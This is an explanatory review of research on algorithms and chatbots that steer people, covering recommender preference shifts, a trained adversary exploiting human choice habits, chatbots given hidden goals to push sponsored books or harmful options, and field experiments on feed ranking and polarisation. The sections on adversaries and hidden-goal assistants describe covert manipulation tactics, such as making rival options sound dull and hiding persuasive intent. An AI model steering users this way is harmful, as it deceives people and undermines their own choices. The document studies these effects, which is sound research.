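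Another approach lets the agent plan ahead but excludes from its reward any effects of its actions that pass through a change in the user's preferences. Sebastian Farquhar and others proposed such "path-specific objectives" in 2022. In the news example, the calculation would score later rounds as though the reader had never become partisan. Divisive news would then be worth 0.1 per round throughout, and ordinary news would score higher however far ahead the agent planned.

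The method needs a causal model that can work out what the reader would have clicked on if their tastes had not changed. Clicks may reveal little about that, as Alice and Bob's identical records show. The method also removes only the incentive to change preferences, so they can still change by accident, as they did with Jiang and colleagues' recommender, which just showed people what they liked. The 2024 paper groups the method with those that rely on natural shifts, so it has the same weaknesses. One is that the agent gets no credit for helping a person develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

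Safe-shift penalties discourage accidental changes in preferences because they score the result, whatever caused it. They also penalise good changes for the same reason. A user who discovers opera through a recommender and loves it now has tastes that differ both from their initial ones and from those they would have developed with random lists. The penalty can't distinguish this change from what happened to Bob. A related proposal, which *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* attributes to Kalimeris and others, looks for a stable point at which recommendations no longer change the user's preferences. But stability is a poor guide to whether a user is well served, since Bob's preferences may also be stable once he is fully converted.

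Burr and colleagues suggest adding negative feedback. A news feed could occasionally promote a different range of opinions, and a game could reduce its rewards or limit playing time for people at risk of addiction. In the opening arithmetic, the aim is to bring a multiplier of 1.1 below 1. The correction can be small, but it has to suit the person, and a designer who doesn't know the multiplier may correct too little or too much.

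Negative feedback also needs a target, like the temperature set on a thermostat. A feed that "corrects" a reader's politics needs a political position to steer toward, and choosing that position for other people is paternalistic, even if the designer means well. Burr and colleagues raise this concern, and add that some minority groups value narrow feeds as places to talk about their identity without fear of criticism. If the backfire effect is real, showing people opposing views could also strengthen the beliefs it is supposed to moderate. A company that earns money from engagement has little reason to make its product less engaging, so the change might need regulation or a different way of making money.

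These objections apply less to limits that users set themselves. If someone asks an app to stop after half an hour, enforcing that limit when they want one more video still means judging that their earlier wish should count over their current one. But that judgement relies on what the user said, rather than on a designer's guess about who they would have been without the app.

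## Laboratory experiments on people steered by algorithms

Researchers can test whether an algorithm would find weaknesses in real people by giving a learning program a target, such as getting volunteers to prefer the left of two buttons, and letting it try to steer them. This is a more direct test than a simulation, which can't settle the question.

### An agent trained to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with three simple tasks. A program that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than volunteers could provide, so it practised on an imitation of them. The method has three steps:

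1. People do the task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, learns to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. A second program, the "adversary", does the task many times with this network in place of a person. It controls what the simulated person sees or earns, and gets a reward when the simulated person does what the experimenters want.
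3. New volunteers do the task with the trained adversary in control. In two of the three tasks, the network also follows each volunteer's choices, and the adversary uses its summary to decide what to do next.

In the choice task, a person repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay out. Its goal is to make people pick a target square, but it has to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square, so always picking one would earn the same as always picking the other. The network learned from 484 people in an earlier study, and 157 new people then faced the adversary. They picked the target on 70% of trials. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% that equal payouts might suggest, rather than with a control group.

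The adversary's main advantage was that people see only the result for the square they pick. In simulations, it assigned the target's rewards to trials when the person was likely to pick the target, and the other square's rewards to trials when the person was unlikely to pick that square. It often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the person had settled on the target, it rewarded that choice only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and barely affected the person's choices. If the person tried the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

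Judging each square by one's own results is a sensible rule of thumb if the payouts don't depend on one's habits. The adversary exploited this rule by making those results unrepresentative. It also had to learn human habits specifically. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, the standard algorithm that Kasirzadeh and Evans used in their simulated recommender. That adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the model that imitated people to choose it only 58% of the time.

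The second task measured how well people can hold back a response. In 350 trials, they had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could change only when the rare shapes appeared, and it got no information about how each person was doing. The imitation was built from the responses of 770 people. The 139 new participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People tend to make more errors as the task goes on, so the adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful.

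The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the person got 20 units, worth a cent each, and decided how many to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose what share to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a model to imitate how 232 people played, then used it to train two adversaries. They trained one to maximise its own earnings, and it played against 209 new people. They trained the other to equalise the two players' total earnings, and it played against 155.

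The selfish adversary earned more than one that repaid at random. It began with generous repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary reduced the gap between the players' earnings. It also had to start by building trust, because the players can't earn equal amounts if the person invests too little. Someone who invests 4 units keeps 16, and the adversary receives only 12, so the person is ahead even if the adversary returns nothing. If the person invests 10, the adversary receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20.

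Both adversaries therefore opened in much the same way, though their goals were opposite. A single generous repayment is also what Burr and colleagues call a trade, because it benefits the person. The selfish adversary's exploitation is visible only over the whole sequence of rounds.

### Detecting a steered user

In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed how such reward schedules affect people. They replaced the imitation network with one of only four units, which is easier to interpret, and looked for its fixed points. A fixed point is the level at which a person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening, such as picking one square and getting no reward.

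In the choice task, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to 1.11 under the adversary. If these are log-odds, they correspond to choosing an option 44% and 75% of the time. In a second abstract with the same title, George and colleagues report that the fixed points for rewarded choices didn't shift significantly. The steering may therefore have worked mainly by changing how people responded when they got no reward. This would fit the fact that the adversary rewarded choices only occasionally, since people used to occasional rewards have less reason to give up after an unrewarded choice.

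George and colleagues propose an audit based on this result. An auditor would fit the small network to a user's behavioural records, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag the user if that point had drifted outside the normal range. The auditor wouldn't need access to the company's code, but would need a normal range from people whom no algorithm was steering, who may be hard to find among a large platform's users. Drift wouldn't show whether the user was worse off, because an algorithm that helped someone form a good habit could also cause it.

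They also report that people's fixed points at baseline predict how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60, and suggest identifying people at risk before any manipulation begins. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, some of this correlation is built into the measure, since people who start lower have further to rise. A better test would be to predict how new people will respond to the adversary before they face it.

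### Changing the order of a feed

A feed controls the order in which its users see posts. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, measured the effect of this order using screenshots of Reddit's popular feed. They rotated the ten posts in each screenshot so that the same post appeared at different ranks but mostly kept the same neighbours. The 585 participants each saw three sets of posts and picked one to three from each set that they wanted to read more about.

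Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 cut the odds that someone would pick it by about 40%. For example, if 30% of people would pick a post at the top, about 20% would pick it lower down. Only 27 participants (4.6%) named position as one of their reasons, while 550 named the post's content. People may choose by content but look more carefully at the first few posts, which would explain both results.

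People's ratings suggest that position worked through attention rather than trust. A post's rank had no clear effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought it was. If they had assumed that the first posts were the best, they should have rated them higher. Showing or hiding the numbers of upvotes and comments had no clear effect either, perhaps because all ten posts were already popular.

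Chan and colleagues set the ranks themselves. In a real feed, clicks also change the ranks, so a small advantage can grow. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested this loop in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), using lists of ten news articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum.

First, 432 people saw randomly ordered lists of articles. Each step up the list raised an article's chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article had about $1.09^9 \approx 2.2$ times the chance of the bottom one. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with strong views were more likely to say they would like or share what they had clicked on (about 50%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else).

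Another 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants' behaviour. In the neutral version, everyone shared one ranking and each click added 1 point to an article's popularity. In the other version, people on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate rankings, and a click followed by a like or share added 101 points. Suppose a strongly partisan reader likes or shares half the articles they click on and a moderate reader 35%. The partisan's average click then adds $1 + 0.5 \times 100 = 51$ points and the moderate's adds 36. The partisan therefore has more influence on what the moderate sees next, and because the rankings are separate, readers on the other side no longer counteract it.

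With the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 in the shared list, but 5.5 in the list for right-leaning readers. People in the centre didn't change their behaviour significantly.

The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it can't separate their effects. In simulations based on the first group's behaviour, each increased polarised reading, and personalisation had the larger effect. Each version of each topic also had only three independent runs. Clicks within a run depend on earlier ones, so thousands of clicks are weaker evidence than they seem. The results held when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but there were too few runs for a significance test that treated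 each complete run as one observation.

The participants also had to click on exactly one political article per list, whereas a real user could skip politics. The experiment measured only what people chose to read, so it provides no evidence that anyone's opinions became more extreme.

### People who know that the agent is learning

None of these participants had any reason to think about what an algorithm would learn from their clicks. Game models of strategic users predict that people who do think about this will behave differently. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* tests this with a purpose-built music player. The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, whatever participants did, so the groups differed systematically only in what the researchers told them.

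Half the participants read that the music player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The rest read that the study was about the general population's tastes. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes per session on average, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more.

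Before the second session, some participants also read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for the second.

Some of this may be obedience, since people who hear that likes matter may assume that the researchers want more of them. The researchers reply that people expecting recommendations also used the pause and back buttons more, although no instructions mentioned these. This answers the objection well for the effect of expecting recommendations, but less well for the effect of the instructions about likes. If people followed those instructions to improve their own recommendations, the instructions should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers looked for this pattern and found no strong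 evidence of it.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants described doing something similar on real platforms. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. These habits may protect people from steering, but they also make it harder to predict how people will respond to a new algorithm. An adversary trained on an imitation of unsuspecting people might do worse against people who knew what it was trained to do. Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment didn't test this.

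### Assistants with a hidden goal

A chatbot that gives advice can describe the options as well as rank them. In three trials from 2025 and 2026, researchers wrote a hidden goal into a chatbot's instructions and measured its effect on people's choices. The chatbots didn't learn these goals from reward, so the trials don't test whether training would produce such goals.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate four options, one good and three harmful, in imaginary situations. The situations were either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional, such as handling a conflict. Participants then talked to an assistant and rated the options again. In the emotional situations, they switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with a neutral assistant and 42.3% with one that had a hidden goal. In the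 financial situations, the rates were 35.8% and 62.3% according to the abstract, but 28.3% and 61.4% according to the results section.

Another version of the assistant also had a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, but it did no better than the one with only a hidden goal. More than three-quarters of participants found each manipulative assistant helpful. But the choices were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by taking bad advice and had little reason to check it.

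In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave 2,012 regular e-book readers a more realistic choice. Each chose one e-book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or one of five leading language models. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were "sponsored", so on average they were no better or worse than the others.

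| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy here means the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

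The hidden goal had a much larger effect than the switch from a search engine to a chatbot. Putting sponsored books first in the search results had surprisingly little effect, since people choosing at random would pick them 20% of the time. If each step up the list raised a result's chance of being chosen by 9%, as in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment, the top two of ten results would get about 27% of choices. People probably look further down a list when choosing a book to keep than when picking something to read briefly.

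Salvi and colleagues also examined how the persuading chatbots worked. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached more warnings to the other books or described them more flatly. The chatbots also praised the sponsored books, but this was a weaker predictor of success. Because the chatbots adapted to each conversation, the finding doesn't prove that these tactics caused the choices, but it suggests that a chatbot can steer people by making most of the options sound dull, without saying anything false about them. Participants had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed an obvious defence.

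The labels had no statistically significant effect on choices, but they may have had a modest one. Salvi and colleagues planned their sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, and the observed drop was 5.7 points. They also tested the labelled version on people recruited about two weeks after those who used the unlabelled one.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so another explanation is that they didn't care much which book they got. A choice like that should be easier to steer than one people care about. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book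 fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group.

The largest trial had less uniform results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which made the model. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction. A comparison group read one-sided cards, so the experiment measured what conversation adds to slanted text.

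On policy and investments, the model changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, and it made people more willing to sign a petition about the policy or stake a small bonus on their investment plan. On supplements, neither version of the model had a significant effect on what people were willing to do. The version not told to use manipulative tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening the beliefs of people who already leaned its way. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

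When the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies about policy contained one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% without those instructions, according to another language model that graded the replies. Yet the two versions were about equally effective on policy. Sabour and colleagues' list of tactics also made little difference. An inspector who searched only for manipulative phrases would therefore probably miss much of a hidden goal's influence.

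### Small stakes, short sessions and no way out

All these experiments weakened one of the user's main defences, the ability to leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an agent that pushes too hard loses the user. But paid volunteers lose their fee if they leave, so they have a reason to stay with an adversary or a chatbot that they would otherwise abandon.

The stakes were also much lower than in many real decisions, since a smiley face was worth a cent. People might take more care over a mortgage, although a lender would have more to gain by steering them and could use personal information that these experimenters lacked. The sessions were short, with Salvi and colleagues' typical participant finishing in about 11 minutes. Their study didn't follow people over repeated visits, which could make people more trusting or more suspicious. These experiments are good evidence that steering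 is possible, but they don't test whether it lasts.

The size of the effects also depends on the limits the experimenters set. In the choice task, the adversary had to give each square 25 payouts. Without that limit, it could have paid out only on the target and probably got well above 70%, while with only one payout per square it could have done very little. A real company's limits come from its costs, its competitors and the law, so the 70% figure can't be applied to its users.

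## Field experiments on feeds rewarded by clicks

Researchers have also rearranged the feeds and search results that people use every day. Participants in these experiments use their own accounts, look for things they want, and can leave when they like. Some researchers work with the company, which changes its ranking. Others pay users to switch a setting, or ask them to install a browser extension, a small program that rearranges a page before the user sees it. An extension doesn't need the company's permission, but it usually works only on desktop computers, so it misses what people see on their phones.

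### How far a search engine can move clicks

The first result on a search page gets the most clicks, partly because it is often the best one and partly because it comes first. To separate these effects, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used an extension that sometimes swapped the results. They wanted to estimate a search engine's "performative power", which is how much a platform could change what its users do by changing its algorithm:

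$$PP = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{a_0}(q) - z_a(q) \rVert_1$$

Here $a_0$ is the present arrangement of the page, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of alternatives the platform could use, $\mathcal{Q}$ is a population of searches, and $z_a(q)$ is the outcome of search $q$ under arrangement $a$. For each alternative, the formula averages the size of the change over all searches, then takes the largest average ("sup" means, in effect, the maximum).

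Suppose the outcome of a search is 1 if the user clicks on the result that Google would normally put first, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements, so an experiment can only compare the click rates of two groups of searches. The difference between these rates is a lower bound on performative power, because opposite changes cancel out in an average. If a new arrangement prevented this click in 30 of 100 searches and caused it in 5 others, the click rate would fall by 0.25, although the outcome of 35 searches had changed.

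The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 people the researchers had recruited personally. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement of the results at random. After cleaning, the data contained 45,625 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. The result normally ranked first got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when swapped with the second. Swapping it with the third lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over this outcome is at least 0.27.

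The first result got the most clicks on average in every arrangement. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so the ranking also reflects what people are looking for. Position seems to matter more on Google, where moving down one place cut the odds of selection by 58%, than in Chan and colleagues' laboratory study of Reddit posts, where moving from the top to the bottom half of the list cut them by about 40%. This may be because people who want a single answer have more reason to stop at the first acceptable result.

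Advertisements and shopping boxes also take clicks from the ordinary results. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the box alone reduced clicks on the first result by 23%. The box and a drop of one place together reduced them by 53%, and adding advertisements brought the reduction to 66%.

These figures bear on the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites and giving its own service prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving while it is among the top two results. If Google could take away at least $0.8 \times 66\%$ of those clicks, it could redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic. The 53% figure leaves out advertisements, so it is closer to what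 the case was about, and it would give about 24%.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The arrangement also changed from one search to the next, so participants had little chance to learn that the first result had become less reliable. A search engine that permanently demoted good results might lose its users' trust, as in the models of persuasion. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation ended after one week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. The extension recorded only clicks, so it doesn't show whether people were worse off with the result they chose.

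### What Twitter users said they wanted

Clicks alone can't show whether a feed gives people what they want or plays on their weaknesses. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) therefore asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The study needed no collaboration with Twitter, as Pandey and Milli explain.

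Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one rules out the simple explanation that feeds are angry because people follow angry accounts. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings typically vary.

| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
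| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

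If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time.

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet participants said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they wanted its political tweets less. We would expect this if the algorithm had learned partly from clicks that people make against their better judgement. But because participants slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall, the evidence doesn't support the claim that it mostly shows people things they don't want. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry tweets.

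Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They gave each of a person's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These were less angry and less partisan than those in the ranked feed, and readers felt happier.

A drawback of the simulated feed was that it showed people fewer tweets from the other side. It was also less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about the same. It was no better than the ranked feed at improving readers' views of either side. Following people's considered wishes may therefore make a feed more comfortable without making it fairer. When Milli and colleagues broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet, they greatly reduced hostility to opponents without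 giving people more content from their own side.

Nobody used this feed, and its 20 candidates were a tiny fraction of what Twitter could have shown. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. With a larger selection, people might have chosen more civil tweets from their opponents.

### Whether people prefer calmer feeds in use

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did use alternatives to a feed ranked by engagement. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues built three and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them in chronological order, and the third gave less prominence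 to toxic posts and very frequent posters.

Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed. After the election, it contained nearly 80% more, and people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, used an extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also ranked toxic posts lower. The other three added news from credible sources, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The analysis covered 9,386 people over six months around the same election. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the first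 two rankings, but the platforms didn't run the experiment.

Across all five rankings, people reported slightly fewer positive experiences than those with the usual feeds. They spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. So a feed designed to reduce division can be less pleasant to use, and can also hold people's attention for longer. Because these results pool five different rankings, it is hard to tell what people disliked.

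These results matter commercially because most platforms earn their money from advertising and need people to keep looking at it, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment that found toxic content raises engagement. The extra time on X suggests that a company can remove such content without losing its audience if something equally interesting takes its place.

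### Habits and self-set limits

Long interaction might change a user by forming a habit, where using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. In "Digital Addiction", published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure habit separately from a lack of self-control. About 2,000 Americans installed an app that recorded how long they used social media, YouTube and web browsers on their phones, so the researchers didn't need the platforms' help.

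To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over about three weeks. The group used 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group during the paid period, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Almost anyone might cut back for money, but if past use had no effect on present desire, the group should have returned to its old level as soon as the payments stopped.

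To measure self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, without paying them to use it. Only people who expect to give in to temptation have a reason to set such limits. Participants with the tool used these apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day, which suggests that many of them expected to use the apps too much without it.

The two tests are separate because people can be happy with a habit, such as reading a newspaper every morning, and can lack self-control over something that isn't habit-forming. Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure depends on the model, since nobody can observe how long the same people would have spent online with perfect self-control. Some participants may also have set limits because they thought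 the researchers wanted them to.

The gap of 56 minutes shrank to 19 and then 12, so the change lasted but didn't grow. These are averages, which could hide a minority whose use kept increasing. The experiment also measured the effect of the apps as a whole, and messages from friends could create a habit even if the feed were chronological. The study is strong evidence that social media use is habit-forming, but it can't show how much of the habit comes from an agent that learns what holds people's attention.

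### Emotions on Facebook and the 2020 election

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether its feed could change people's feelings. For one week, it hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, which only a huge sample could detect. Counting words also can't distinguish a change in mood from a wish to match the tone of other people's posts.

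The method caused more concern than the effect. Facebook hadn't asked these users for permission or told them about the experiment. It relied on the general terms they had accepted when they joined. Cornell University, where the academics had worked, decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent.

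Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave more than 20,000 users of each platform either their usual ranked feed or a chronological one for three months. The chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms and changed the political content they saw, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Stray and colleagues note that related experiments also found no effect from minimising reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources or removing political advertisements.

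Some critics doubted that the comparison was typical. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. The "usual" feed therefore showed less misinformation than normal during part of the experiment, which could have made ranking seem less harmful than it usually is. This objection is strongest for the finding that the ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Whether the emergency changes could explain the lack of any effect on attitudes is less clear. Guess and colleagues had cautioned in the original paper that results might differ in another period or over a longer time.

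Others objected to Meta's role, since the company carried out the changes and paid the research costs. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text of the papers, which answers the charge that it could have suppressed unwelcome findings. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous but described it as "independence by permission", because the academics relied on Meta for access and knowledge of its systems.

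### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An experiment that turns an algorithm off might find no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's views when they first started using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one. X took no part in the experiment. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people.

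Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one used X more and became more conservative on several questions. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and had a less favourable view of the Ukrainian president. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

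For the 3,759 people already on the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither switching the feed on nor switching it off changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow such accounts. Their chronological feeds then also contained more conservative posts. People who switched the algorithm off kept the accounts it had led them to follow, so much of its influence could have remained. If the same happened on Facebook, that would help explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes.

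Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from those who had accepted the default, for example by caring more about control. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

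It is also uncertain how much the reward for engagement contributed to the conservative shift. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, so the algorithm favoured popular content. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences probably do not explain the whole pattern. But a company can favour some content for other reasons, and this experiment tested the algorithm as a whole.

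### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects could partly offset each other. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; journal publication 2025). They used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic actions. An extension then moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. The study was independent of X, according to Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

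Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Showing people less hostile content made them about 2 degrees warmer, and showing them more made them about 2 degrees colder. These opposite effects make it more likely that the hostile posts themselves were responsible.

Stray and colleagues found that their five rankings, taken together, narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They say this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. But the effect on their overall index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations, too small to notice in any one person. These results are compatible because the yearly growth in the national gap is also small compared with the differences between individuals.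 The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

A feed can also change what people believe about others without changing their own behavior. In the Bluesky experiment, reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), people with the engagement feed saw their networks as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users considered toxic posts. Their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly. The instructions warned participants that they might notice a different feed, but asked them to use Bluesky as usual. The false impression resembles the belief loop that Burr and colleagues described, in which readers treat a selected feed as a fair sample of opinion.

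### Why the results differ

| Platform and year | Who changed the feed | Length | What changed | Effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Meta, with academics | 3 months | chronological instead of ranked | none detected |
| X, 2023 | users, whom researchers paid to choose a setting | 7 weeks | ranked instead of chronological, and the reverse | more conservative with ranking on; none detected with it off |
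| X, 2024 | researchers, with an extension | 10 days | more or fewer hostile posts | about 2 degrees colder or warmer to the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | researchers, with an extension | 6 months | five alternative rankings | gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees |
| Bluesky, 2024 | researchers, with their own feeds | 8 weeks | ranked by engagement instead of chronological | others seemed more hostile |

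Longer experiments didn't find larger effects on feelings. The ten-day study on X found a bigger change than the six-month one, probably because it targeted hostile posts more directly. An immediate reaction to a feed may also differ from a lasting change. Most of these effects were measured by surveys that people answered during the experiment or as it ended, so they don't show whether the change would last after people returned to the old feed.

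Even three months may be short compared with the years people had spent on these platforms. Suppose a new feed would eventually shift someone's feelings by 10 degrees, and 5% of the remaining shift happens each month. After three months the shift would be only $10 \times (1 - 0.95^3) \approx 1.4$ degrees. An experiment too small to detect a 1.4-degree shift would miss the eventual 10-degree effect.

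The choice of comparison matters at least as much. A chronological feed contains whatever a person's contacts have posted, so switching to one from a ranked feed can have opposite effects on two platforms. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the switch increased the amount of political content people saw. On X in 2023, people saw slightly less political content in the chronological feed than in the ranked one. The algorithm can also influence a chronological feed by changing whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X. An experiment that uses such a feed as its baseline may therefore underestimate the algorithm's effect.

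All of these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small number of people, so the people who write posts still had the same incentive to write whatever the usual ranking rewarded. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiments, and it applies to their own study too.

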